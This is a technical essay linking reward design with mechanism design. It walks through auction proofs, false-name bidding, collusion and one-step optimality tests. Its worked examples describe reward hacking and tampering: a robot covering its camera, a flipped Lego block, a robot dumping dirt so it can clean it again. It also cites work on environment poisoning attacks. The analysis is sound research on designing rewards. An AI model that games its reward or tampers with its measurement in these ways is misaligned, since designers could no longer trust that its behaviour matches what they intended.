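# Proving That Intended Behaviour Dominates in a Reward Function, and Where Such Proofs Fail

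## What it would mean to prove that intended behaviour dominates

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what a software agent does or brings about, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns a high total. This works when the behaviour with the highest total is also the behaviour the designer had in mind. Often it isn't, and designers usually find out by training the agent and watching what it does. Economists who write the rules of auctions and votes can prove for some sets of rules, before anyone takes part, that honest play serves each participant best. Reward designers would like similar proofs that the intended behaviour earns the highest total.

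*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for each room it cleans in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. To prove that this reward is sound, the designer would have to show that cleaning the house earns more than anything else the robot could do. The robot might clean only the room with the highest reward, tip out the bin and sweep up the same dirt twice, or hang a cloth over the camera that checks the floor. Comparing the rewards for different rooms takes simple arithmetic. The bin matters only if the robot can lift it, and the cloth matters only if the reward depends on what the camera records. The paper's model includes neither, because it gives the robot only eight options, one for each combination of rooms. A proof about those eight options would be correct, but its usefulness to the owner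 would depend on whether the real robot can do anything else.

### Rewards, policies and hacking

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$ (where the robot stands, which rooms are dirty), a set of actions $A$, and a transition model $T$, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The transition model is the physics of the task. The MDP also has a starting state, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1. A policy $\pi$ is a complete rule for choosing actions in every situation, with or without randomness. Following a policy yields rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and their discounted return is

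$$G=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. The value of the policy, $J(\pi)$, is the return it earns on average.

A three-cell corridor illustrates these ideas. The example comes from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning. A step left or right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the right-hand cell and no other reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent always moves right, its value $v$ from the middle cell satisfies $v = 0.8 + 0.2\times 0.9\times v$, because after a failed step it is still in the middle cell and its future reward is discounted once. That gives $v\approx 0.976$. The same policy has a value of about 0.857 from the left-hand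 cell. No policy does better from either cell, since any other move only delays the reward.

Unlike the corridor, most real tasks have two reward functions. The true reward is what the designer values, and the proxy reward is what the agent receives. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that is worse by the true reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The proxy reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by turning the block upside down without stacking it. Terms in this area are used loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering among the synonyms and closely related terms. Tampering deserves its own name. It means raising the recorded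 reward by changing the process that measures or computes it, as with the cloth over the camera, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of hacking.

Skalse and colleagues also give the idea a formal version. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

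Two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. This condition covers every policy, whereas dominance only requires the intended policy to rank first. A proxy can rank the intended policy first and still be hackable because it puts two bad policies in the wrong order. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable does not settle whether the resulting policy will do well or badly. Dominance is therefore easier to secure than unhackability, but it is also more fragile, because it gives no protection when the agent learns a policy that is not optimal under the proxy.

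### What mechanism designers prove

*Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, by Nisan, describes mechanism design as a branch of economic theory with an engineering perspective. The designer starts with a social choice function, which maps all participants' preferences to one outcome, such as giving an item to whoever values it most. Preferences are private, so the rules must rely on what people report, and people may gain by lying. Nisan calls a social choice function incentive compatible if no participant can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever their true preferences and whatever the others report.

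Behind this stands the notion of a dominant strategy. Write $x_i$ for the strategy of player $i$, $x_{-i}$ for everything the other players do, and $U_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. In the definition that Etessami, in *Strategic Games*, gives to students, $x_i$ is dominant if

$$\forall x_i'\;\;\forall x_{-i}:\quad U_i(x_{-i};x_i)\;\ge\;U_i(x_{-i};x_i').$$

A player with a dominant strategy does not need to guess what the others will do. The best-known mechanism that gives players a dominant strategy is the second-price auction, where that strategy is to bid one's true value.

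Garrido-Merchán treats reward design as mechanism design with a single agent. The designer commits to a reward function, and the agent responds with the policy that is best for it under that function. The designer must therefore choose rewards that make the desired policy the agent's best response.

| Mechanism design | Reward design | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Social choice function | Specification of the intended behaviour | What the designer wants to happen |
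| Payment rule | Reward function | What the designer can set |
| Equilibrium play | Optimal policy under the reward | How the agents respond |
| Incentive compatibility | Intended behaviour earns the most | What the designer must prove |
| Failure of incentive compatibility | Reward hacking | How the design goes wrong |

The translation is good, but the last row needs care. Incentive compatibility fails whenever some unintended policy earns more than the intended one. Hacking also requires the unintended policy to be worse by the true reward, and sometimes it is better. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. If AlphaGo's designers had defined intended play as what strong humans play, a reward for winning would have failed their test,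 though that failure would have been harmless. The result therefore depends heavily on which behaviour the designer counts as intended. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer name a set of acceptable policies, so more than one good way to do the job can count.

The two settings also differ in whether the agent has preferences of its own. A bidder in an auction has a private value for the item, and the payment is added to or taken from that value. The textbook reinforcement learner's entire payoff is the reward, so it has no private value for the designer to ask about. This makes the designer's task easier, provided the agent fits the textbook description. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, instead model an agent whose own preferences are unknown to the designer. The designer's reward is added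 to those preferences.

A bidder submits a number, while a robot acts on the world. For agents that act, Bergemann and colleagues require an incentive-compatible mechanism to make it best for the agent to report honestly what it is and what it can do, and then to carry out the action the mechanism recommends. The mechanism must also deter the agent from misreporting and then disobeying. When the agent has nothing to report, as with the cleaning robot, only the obedience requirement remains.

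### Dominance when there is only one agent

Etessami's definition quantifies over what the other players do, and the cleaning robot has no other players. If the designer knows the MDP completely, the second quantifier has nothing to range over. Write $M$ for the environment, $J_M$ for value in that environment, $\Pi$ for the set of policies under comparison and $\pi^*$ for the intended policy. Dominance is then plain optimality:

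$$\forall \pi\in\Pi:\quad J_M(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J_M(\pi).$$

As it stands this is too easy to satisfy. A reward function that pays the same for everything makes every policy optimal, the intended one included, and it gives the agent no reason to clean. The designer needs a strict inequality somewhere. Abel and colleagues put it between the set of acceptable policies $\Pi_G$ and all the rest:

$$\forall \pi_g\in\Pi_G\;\;\forall \pi_b\in\Pi\setminus\Pi_G:\quad J_M(\pi_g)\;>\;J_M(\pi_b).$$

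In the stricter version, which they take as standard, the acceptable policies must also tie for first place. The looser version allows some acceptable policies to be better than others, as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. The optimality margin is the amount by which the intended policy beats its closest competitor. A strict inequality guarantees that this margin is above zero, but not that it is large.

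Usually the designer does not know the environment completely. Floors vary, motors wear, and a robot sold in thousands will work in thousands of different houses. Here the quantifier over other players finds a use again, with the unknown physics in their place. Let $\mathcal M$ be the class of environments that the designer considers possible. Dominance now means optimality in every one of them:

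$$\forall M\in\mathcal M\;\;\forall \pi\in\Pi:\quad J_M(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J_M(\pi).$$

Suppose the designer of the corridor does not know that a step succeeds with probability 0.8, only that the probability $p$ is above zero. The value of always moving right from the middle cell is then $p/(1-0.9(1-p))$, which varies a good deal with $p$, but moving right is optimal for every $p$, so it dominates over the whole class. Now add one more corridor to the class, identical except that its two buttons are swapped. Whichever button an agent in the middle presses first is a mistake in one of the two corridors. The agent can notice the mistake, switch and do fairly well in both, but no policy is optimal in both, so no policy dominates.

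Each corridor has its own optimal policy, as any ordinary finite MDP does. Dominance is the stronger claim that a single policy is optimal in every environment, and it can be false.

When no policy dominates, designers can use weaker standards. They can weigh the possible environments by probability and choose the policy with the best average, or they can choose the policy whose worst case is least bad, $\max_\pi\min_{M} J_M(\pi)$. Game theorists call this worst-case value a security level, meaning what a player can guarantee against any opponent, which here is nature. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the two standards disagree. A good result is worth 10 and a bad one 0. Action $a$ brings the good result with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and action $b$ with a probability of exactly 0.7. At the midpoint of its range, 0.75, $a$ is worth 7.5 and beats $b$, which is worth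 7, but in its worst case $a$ is worth only 6 and loses. Neither action dominates, because $a$ is better when its probability is above 0.7 and worse when it is below. A dominant policy would meet both standards. Designers have much less reason to trust a policy that meets one of them, and they should not treat a proof of worst-case robustness as a proof of dominance.

So far the reward function has stayed fixed while the environment varied. But the designer chooses the reward function, so the proof must show that there is one reward function that makes the intended behaviour best in every environment of the class. Abel and colleagues prove that there may be none, even when each environment has a reward function that works for it alone. They conclude that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. That is too strong as a general rule, because their theorem shows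 only that some classes have no common reward function. The corridors with unknown $p$ do have one. The same paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a common reward function for a finite list of environments whenever one exists. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identify changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the MDP.

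### The five premises

A proof that intended behaviour dominates, whether in one environment or a class of environments, yields a conclusion about a real agent only if five things are true.

1. The list of actions is complete: the agent can do nothing that is missing from $A$.
2. The transition model is correct: actions lead to what $T$ gives for them or, when the proof covers a class, the real environment belongs to $\mathcal M$.
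3. The set of policies is wide enough: $\Pi$ contains every policy the agent might come to follow.
4. The measurement is faithful: the number the agent receives is the number that $R$ assigns to what actually happened.
5. The agent finds the optimum: the policy that comes out of training is one with the highest value.

Designers seldom write these assumptions down. Krakovna and colleagues remark that false assumptions in a task specification are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Writing a formal proof forces designers to state some of them, because they must fix $A$, $T$ and $\Pi$ before they can write the inequality. The assumption that reward is measured faithfully is easier to overlook, because $R$ stands for both the rule the designer wrote and the signal that reaches the agent.

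A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so a proof can list every action correctly and still compare only some of the policies an agent could follow. Abel and colleagues, for instance, consider only deterministic policies, which never randomise.

The premise about the optimum concerns the training process, while the other four describe the task. *RDA* (2026), a paper on a system that produces reward functions from instructions, separates the two in its notation. A learning algorithm $L$ takes an environment $E$ and a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, and the designer looks for the reward function whose resulting policy, $L(E,R)$, best matches the instruction. This formulation does not require $L$ to return the optimal policy, but a proof of dominance assumes that it does. Skalse and colleagues avoid this assumption because reinforcement learning often settles on policies well short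 of the best and can then improve suddenly. Their own definition therefore covers every pair of policies, not only the optimal one.

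## How dominance is proved in auctions, and how extra moves break the proof

Vickrey published the second-price auction in 1961. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, the highest bid wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, the winner bids 10 and pays 8, the highest losing bid. The proof, which is short enough to check by hand, has to show that bidding one's true value is dominant.

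### The proof for one item

Suppose Ana values a painting at 10. Her rivals affect her only through their highest bid, $h$. For honest bidding to dominate, an honest bid must be best for every value of $h$, so there are three cases to check.

- $h$ is below 10, say 8. An honest bid wins, costs 8 and leaves a profit of 2. Any other bid above 8 also wins and also costs 8. A bid below 8 loses and earns nothing.
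- $h$ is above 10, say 12. An honest bid loses and earns nothing. To win, Ana would have to bid 12 or more, and she would pay 12 for a painting worth 10 to her.
- $h$ is exactly 10. Ana either loses or wins at a price of 10, and her profit is zero whatever she bids.

Only the honest bid is best against every $h$, though other bids often tie with it. Against a rival bid of 8, a bid of 13 earns as much as the honest bid of 10. But a bid of 13 loses money whenever $h$ is between 10 and 13, and a bid of 7 misses a profit whenever $h$ is between 7 and 10.

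The argument works because Ana's bid determines whether she wins, not what she pays. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, bidding her true value would earn her nothing, and her best bid would depend on a guess about her rivals' bids. The proof doesn't show whether Ana, or a learning algorithm that bids for her, will work out that bidding her true value is best.

### The proof for many items

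Clarke and Groves later extended the idea, and economists call the general version the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each bidder $m$ reports a value $\hat v_m$ for every package of items she might receive. The auctioneer chooses the allocation $x^*$ with the highest total reported value, then charges bidder $n$

$$p_n=\alpha_n-\sum_{m\neq n}\hat v_m(x^*_m),\qquad \alpha_n=\max_x\sum_{m\neq n}\hat v_m(x_m).$$

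The first term is the most that the other bidders could have had without bidder $n$, and the second is what they get when she takes part. She therefore pays the amount that the others lose because she takes part. With a single painting, the others could have had 8 without Ana and get nothing with her, so she pays 8, as before.

Ausubel and Milgrom also give an example with two identical items. One bidder offers 12 for one item and 13 for both, and the other offers 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item. The first bidder pays $20-12=8$, because that is what a second item would have added for her rival, and the second pays $13-12=1$. Each bidder's price is calculated without using her own report, so identical items can sell at different prices, which may look unfair.

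For the proof, hold the other reports fixed and suppose that some report by bidder $n$ leads to an allocation $x$. Her profit is then

$$v_n(x_n)+\sum_{m\neq n}\hat v_m(x_m)-\alpha_n .$$

She cannot affect $\alpha_n$, which depends only on the others. The rest of her profit is the total value of the allocation, with her own part counted at its true value. If she reports honestly, the auctioneer maximises this total. A false report makes the auctioneer maximise something else, which cannot raise her profit.

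Under weak conditions on the values bidders might have, VCG is the only mechanism based on reported values that makes honesty dominant, always allocates items efficiently and charges losers nothing. Any repair must therefore give up one of these properties or restrict the values bidders might have.

Reward designers use the same construction in the difference reward, which Garrido-Merchán matches with VCG. Each member of a team receives the team's return minus the return the team would have had if that member had taken some default action. The subtracted return does not depend on what the member does, so, like $\alpha_n$, it does not affect which action is best for that member.

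### The revelation principle

Auctions can have many rounds and elaborate messages, but the revelation principle justifies concentrating on ones where people simply report their values. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates the principle to work from 1973 to 1979. If each participant in a mechanism has a dominant strategy, meaning a best message $m_i^*(\theta_i)$ for every possible private type $\theta_i$, then a new mechanism can ask participants for their types and send those messages for them. Honest reporting is dominant in the new mechanism and produces the same outcomes.

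To see why, suppose Ana could gain by lying about her type. Her lie would make the new mechanism send the message that suits some other type. She could have sent that message herself in the original mechanism and gained there too, which contradicts the assumption that her original message was best.

This argument only swaps one permitted message for another. It does not cover registering twice or telephoning another bidder, because neither is a message in the original mechanism. It also proves only that an honest equilibrium exists, so there may be dishonest ones too.

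### One bidder with two names

*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that classical mechanism design treats each reported identity as a distinct agent. But on the internet, a bidder can create a second identity with just a new e-mail address. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) showed that honest bidding under one name is no longer dominant in VCG once bidders can use several.

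Suppose Ana wants two items, A and B, and values the pair at 10. Her rival Ben bids 8 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. Ana can bid 10 for the pair under her own name, or she can register as two people, one bidding 10 for A and the other bidding 10 for B. She wins both items either way.

| Name on the bid | Others' best total without this name | Others' total with this name | Payment |
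|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, bidding 10 for the pair | 8 (Ben gets the pair) | 0 | 8 |
| First false name, 10 for A | 10 (second name gets B) | 10 | 0 |
| Second false name, 10 for B | 10 (first name gets A) | 10 | 0 |

Ana's profit rises from 2 to 10. VCG charges each name for the loss it causes the other bidders, and it treats Ana's second name as a separate bidder. If either name dropped out, the remaining bid of 10 would still beat Ben's 8, so neither name causes Ben a loss on its own. Together they cause him a loss of 8, because he would get the pair if both dropped out, but VCG charges neither name for that loss.

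In Yokoo and colleagues' example, the bidder gains from using two names without exaggerating her values. She values each item at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival bids 12 for the pair. She pays 12 if she bids under one name, but if she bids under two, each offering her true value of 7 for one item, each name pays $12-7=5$, for a total of 10.

Bidding under false names is not a dominant strategy either. If Ben had bid 18, Ana's two bids of 10 would still have won, but she would have paid 8 under each name, or 16 in total for a pair worth 10 to her. She now has to guess what Ben will do, a problem the second-price rule had removed.

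Yokoo and colleagues proved that no payment rule can make an auction of this kind both efficient and proof against bidding under false names.

1. Two separate people each want one item and value it at 10, while a rival offers 12 for the pair. Efficiency gives the items to the two people. Either of them would still win after bidding just over 2, so neither can pay much more than 2, or she would gain by bidding less.
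2. Now let one person value each item at 10 and the pair at 20. She could pose as the two people in step 1, so the auction can charge her no more than about 4 for the pair.
3. Finally, let a person value each item at 5 and the pair at 10. Efficiency gives the pair to the rival, who offers 12. But by claiming to value each item at 10 she gets both for about 4, so honesty is not dominant.

VCG does resist false names if the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another. If Ben had offered 4 for each item separately, each of Ana's names would have paid 4, and she would have gained nothing from the trick. The auctioneer must also refuse bids that break the condition, since one such bid can make false names profitable for someone else. Ausubel and Milgrom showed that the condition is also necessary if bidders may have any values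 that add up across items. Requiring substitutes rules out items worth more together than apart, which are the main reason to let people bid on packages.

Another repair keeps such items but does not always produce the most valuable allocation. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes a protocol that keeps bidders honest even when they can use false names. In simulations, it did better than selling everything as one bundle.

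The revelation principle also still holds, but an honest report must in general cover the names a bidder can use as well as her values, since both are now her private information. Newer designs often fail to account for this. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) finds that few auctions that reward buyers for inviting other buyers are proof against invented ones. In its example, a buyer who would earn nothing by playing honestly collects 0.8 by inventing an acquaintance who bids 0.9.

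### Bidders who act together

Bidders can collude without using false names. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine a sale of two spectrum licences. A large bidder wants only the pair and offers \$2 billion for it. Two small bidders want one licence each and value it at \$0.5 billion. If everyone bids honestly, the small bidders lose. If each of them bids \$2 billion for a single licence, both win and neither pays anything.

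The dominance theorem still holds here. Suppose one small bidder goes back to an honest \$0.5 billion while the other stays at \$2 billion. The honest bidder still gets a licence free, so her own lie had gained her nothing. Her partner now pays \$1.5 billion for a licence worth \$0.5 billion. Each lie helps only the other bidder. The dominance inequality applies to changes in one player's strategy at a time, so it does not cover gains that depend on two players changing together.

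The substitutes condition prevents losing bidders from profiting in this way, but it does not stop winners. Yokoo and colleagues describe two bidders who each value a favourite item at 10, the other item at 9 and the pair at 18. When both bid honestly, each wins her favourite and pays 8. If each claims to want only her favourite, both pay zero.

Some mechanisms do resist collusion by groups of bidders. In one, the auctioneer sets a price, draws the winner at random from everyone who bids more than that, and charges the winner the set price. The item may then not go to the bidder who values it most, and false names become profitable again because each one adds another chance to win the draw. A first-price auction gives partial protection. According to *Bidder collusion* (2006), a cartel that cannot control its members' bids can end all competition among them in a second-price auction but not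 in a first-price one. However, bidders in a first-price auction have no dominant strategy.

### An auctioneer who cheats

The proofs so far assume that the auctioneer follows the rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) drops that assumption. If Ana bids \$100 in a sealed second-price auction and wins, the auctioneer can charge her \$99 even if the next-highest bid was lower, because Ana cannot rule out a rival who bid \$99. The paper calls a deviation safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that the bidder could have seen the same thing had the auctioneer followed the rules. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation would earn the auctioneer more than following the rules.

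Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to such cheating. He charged a trusting elderly customer his full mailed-in bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. A bidder who expects this is in effect facing a first-price auction, and does better by bidding below their true value.

Akbarpour and Li proved a trilemma for auctions that maximise expected revenue and charge only the winner, when bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution. Such an auction can have any two of these properties, but not all three: sealed bids in a single round, honesty as a dominant strategy, and credibility. The second-price auction lacks credibility, and the first-price auction lacks a dominant strategy. The ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, has both but takes many rounds, which is too slow for online advertising auctions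 that must finish in milliseconds.

The ascending auction is credible because it maximises revenue. Staying in until the price reaches one's value remains a bidder's best response to any safe trick by the auctioneer. If such a trick raised revenue, the auctioneer could announce it as a rule, and the new auction would earn more than the maximum, which is impossible.

Cryptographers have since found a way to avoid the trilemma. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes a two-round auction that is revenue-maximising, credible and safe for honest bidders if the distribution of bidders' values meets a regularity condition. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee to some sales with several winners, but the guarantee fails when the restrictions on who can win together are too complicated.

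These repairs also rely on assumptions. The first-price auction is credible only if every bidder knows the correct reserve price, the lowest bid the seller should accept. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, let the reserve depend on a cost only the seller knows. In their example, two bidders each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a seller with zero cost should set a reserve of 1. After receiving a bid of 5/3 from the first bidder, she can tell the second that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller still has the first bid, so she expects about 1.83 instead of 1.67. The ascending auction remains credible even when the seller can misstate the reserve in this way.

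According to Banchio and colleagues, publishing all bids and bidders' identities after the sale, as American and Canadian spectrum auctions do, could make even the second-price auction credible, provided the auctioneer cannot invent bidders.

### The game as written and the game being played

None of this contradicts Vickrey's result that honest bidding is dominant in a second-price auction when each person bids alone under one name and the auctioneer follows the rules. But a particular sale may not meet those conditions. Whether it does is a factual question about identities, private agreements and the auctioneer's conduct, and no theorem about the auction can settle it.

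Adding players and moves to the model helps, but no model includes them all. Akbarpour and Li assume that each bidder knows what he paid and whether he received the item. They note that this excludes an auctioneer who hires pickpockets or sells counterfeit copies to several winners.

A model can also include moves that the real player lacks. The dominance proof still holds for that player unless a missing move is the honest one. Ausubel and Milgrom consider a bidder with \$1.2 billion to spend who values two licences at \$2 billion together. VCG would charge her \$0.8 billion, which she can afford. But if her budget also caps her bids, she cannot report her true value, and they show that she then has no dominant strategy.

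Auction designers can manage these gaps because they have a rulebook. The auctioneer accepts bids and ignores everything else, and a bid has only the effects that the rules give it. For gaps the rules don't close, designers rely on the law, identity checks and published records. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024), in *Shill-Proof Auctions*, observe that much of auction theory leaves cheating sellers and collusion to enforcement outside its models. That enforcement is imperfect, and they cite a finding that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors were shills, fake bidders who push up the price for the seller.

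In terms of the five premises, an auctioneer can largely set the list of actions and the transition model. The designer of a cleaning robot has to discover them, unless she can prove a result that also covers actions she does not know about. If she leaves "tip out the bin" off her list but the robot's arm can reach the bin, the motor commands that tip it over will still work.

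## Checking optimality when every action and the physics are known

Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot has a complete list of the robot's actions and knows where each one leads, and the task has a finite number of states. Proving that the intended behaviour earns the most reward is then a routine calculation.

### Departing from the policy for one step

The smallest version of the task has one room, either dirty or clean, and two actions, clean and wait. The robot earns 1 each time it cleans a dirty room and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The intended policy is to clean a dirty room and wait in a clean one. Its value is 1 from the dirty room and 0 from the clean room, where the robot can earn nothing more.

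We can test this policy by having the robot depart from it for one step and then return to it. In the dirty room, the only possible departure is to wait. The robot then earns 0 now and 1 a step later, for a discounted total of 0.9, which is less than the 1 it earns by cleaning at once. In the clean room, the only departure is to clean again, which earns 0, the same as waiting. Neither departure increases the robot's return, so the intended policy is optimal.

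For the general test, write $V^\pi(s)$ for the value of the intended policy from state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ for the average reward for taking action $a$ there. The policy is optimal from every state exactly when, for every $s$ and every $a$,

$$V^\pi(s)\;\ge\; r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

The right-hand side is the value of taking $a$ once and then following the intended policy. It is usually called the value of action $a$ in state $s$.

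Suppose the robot departs from the policy on several steps and then returns for good. The test shows that its last departure gains nothing, so replacing it with the intended action cannot lower the total. The departure before it is now the last one, and the same argument removes it, and so on back to the start. If the robot never returns, discounting makes distant steps negligible, since a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its undiscounted value and later ones count for even less. The argument does not depend on why the robot departs, so it also covers policies that randomise or remember the past.

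### A robot that can also dump dirt

Suppose the robot has a third action, dumping its bin on the floor, which earns no reward and leaves the room dirty. The intended policy never dumps, so its values are still 1 in the dirty room and 0 in the clean room. But a robot that dumps once in the clean room can clean up a step later and earn 1. Dumping there is therefore worth 0.9, while waiting is worth 0, so the intended policy is no longer optimal.

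A robot that dumps whenever the room is clean does better still. Starting from a dirty room, it earns 1 on every second step, for a total of

$$1+0.9^2+0.9^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.81}\approx 5.26,$$

against 1 for the intended policy.

A designer who only read the rewards would find nothing wrong, because dumping and waiting both give a reward of 0. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measures an action's disadvantage in two ways. The myopic gap compares rewards on the current step, and the global gap also counts later rewards. For dumping in the clean room, the myopic gap is 0 and the global gap is −0.9, so only the global gap reveals the problem.

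The designer can repair the reward by giving 1 for every step that ends with the room clean. The intended policy then earns 1 on every step, which is worth 10, while the loop of dumping and cleaning still earns 1 on every second step, which is worth 5.26. Two states and three actions leave four departures to check. Each cell gives the value of the departure against the value of the intended policy.

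| Departure | Paid for cleaning a dirty room | Paid for ending the step clean |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the dirty room | 0.9 against 1 | 9 against 10 |
| Dump in the dirty room | 0.9 against 1 | 9 against 10 |
| Clean the clean room | 0 against 0 | 10 against 10 |
| Dump in the clean room | **0.9 against 0** | 9 against 10 |

The reward is at most 1 per step, so no robot can earn more than 10 in total, and giving the robot more actions could at best let another policy tie with the intended one. Covering the camera would tie if the reward were computed from the camera's picture. Adding potential-based shaping to the old reward would not have helped, because such shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The designer could also have kept the old reward and penalised each dump by more than 0.9, but she would have to know that the robot can dump.

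The general rule is short. If the intended policy was optimal before, adding an action $b$ breaks the proof if and only if, in some state $s$,

$$r(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,b)\,V^\pi(s')\;>\;V^\pi(s).$$

For each new action, the designer has to run one new test per state. She doesn't have to repeat the old tests, because $V^\pi$ depends only on the actions that the intended policy uses. But she can't predict the new results from the old ones. The other three rows of the table had the same results whether or not the robot could dump in the clean room.

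### The same test as a matrix formula

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, wanted to work out from an agent's behaviour what reward it might be maximising. For this they needed to describe every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the condition is

$$(P_\pi-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every action }a.$$

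Here $R$ is the column of rewards, one for each state. The matrix $P_a$ is the transition model for action $a$, and its row for state $s$ gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes $a$ in $s$. The matrix $P_\pi$ does the same for the intended policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The result has one entry for each state, and no entry may be negative.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019) note in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inverse in the middle equals the sum $I+\gamma P_\pi+\gamma^2P_\pi^2+\dots$, so its row for state $s$ gives the discounted number of visits the policy makes to each state after starting in $s$. Multiplying the inverse by the rewards gives the policy's value from every state. The factor $P_\pi-P_a$ then compares where the policy leads on the next step with where action $a$ would lead.

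For the cleaning robot, put the dirty room first and the clean room second, and pay 1 for being in the clean room. The intended policy always leads to the clean room, so

$$(I-0.9P_\pi)^{-1}R=\begin{pmatrix}1&9\\0&10\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9\\10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The dirty room is worth 9 here instead of 10 because the robot gets its first reward a step later, once it is in the clean room. From either state, dumping leads to the dirty room while the intended policy leads to the clean one, so dumping loses $10-9=1$. Waiting loses 1 in the dirty room and 0 in the clean room. All of these entries are at least zero, so the policy is optimal.

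The formula contains no reward for the current step. Oh derives it in his lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the one-step test, where a reward that depends only on the state is the same for every action and so drops out of the comparison. When the reward depends on the action, as it did when the robot earned 1 for cleaning, it doesn't drop out and the designer needs the longer inequality.

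The designer can also use the formula to find a reward. If she fixes the policy and the physics and treats $R$ as unknown, the formula becomes a set of linear inequalities that standard software can solve. She needs to exclude useless solutions, because $R=0$ always satisfies the inequalities, as Komanduru and Honorio point out. Any other reward that is the same in every state also satisfies them.

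For some policies, state rewards can do no better than a tie. For example, suppose a patrol robot should switch between two rooms on every step. If one room had a higher reward, the robot would do better to stay there, so both rooms must have the same reward, and then every policy ties. Rewarding the robot for changing rooms solves the problem, but that reward no longer depends on the state alone.

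### Comparing whole policies

Some proofs compare the total scores of whole policies instead of testing single actions. This looks much harder, because 10 states and 4 actions give $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ deterministic policies, and the intended one has to score higher than all the others.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) found a way to avoid this in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, which studies an attacker who alters a learner's rewards or physics to make it adopt a chosen policy. Like an honest designer, the attacker has to prove that the chosen policy beats all others. Two deterministic policies are neighbours if they choose different actions in exactly one state. The paper proves that a policy beats every other deterministic policy by at least $\epsilon$ if and only if it beats every neighbour by at least $\epsilon$. A policy has $|S|\cdot|A|-|S|$ neighbours, so 30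 comparisons are enough in the example. The lemma also gives an optimal policy's margin, because it implies that no other deterministic policy scores higher than the optimal policy's best neighbour.

A neighbouring policy makes its change every time it visits the state. The neighbour that dumps in the clean room therefore repeats the whole loop of dumping and cleaning, which is worth 5.26 from the dirty room under the original reward, whereas the one-step test gave dumping a value of 0.9.

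Rakhsha and colleagues proved the lemma for agents that maximise their average reward per step, in environments where every policy keeps visiting every state. The extended version of the paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), also covers discounted rewards, but still requires every policy to have some chance of visiting every state. With discounting, a designer can meet this requirement by giving the robot a positive probability of starting in each state.

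An example shows why the requirement matters. Suppose the robot always starts in the hall. The intended policy is to go to the kitchen, which earns 1. The robot could go to the attic instead, where cleaning would earn 5 on the next step, but the intended policy there is to stand still and earn nothing.

- If only the choice in the hall changes, the robot goes to the attic, stands still and earns 0.
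- If only the choice in the attic changes, the robot never gets there and still earns 1.
- If both change, it earns $0.9\times5=4.5$.

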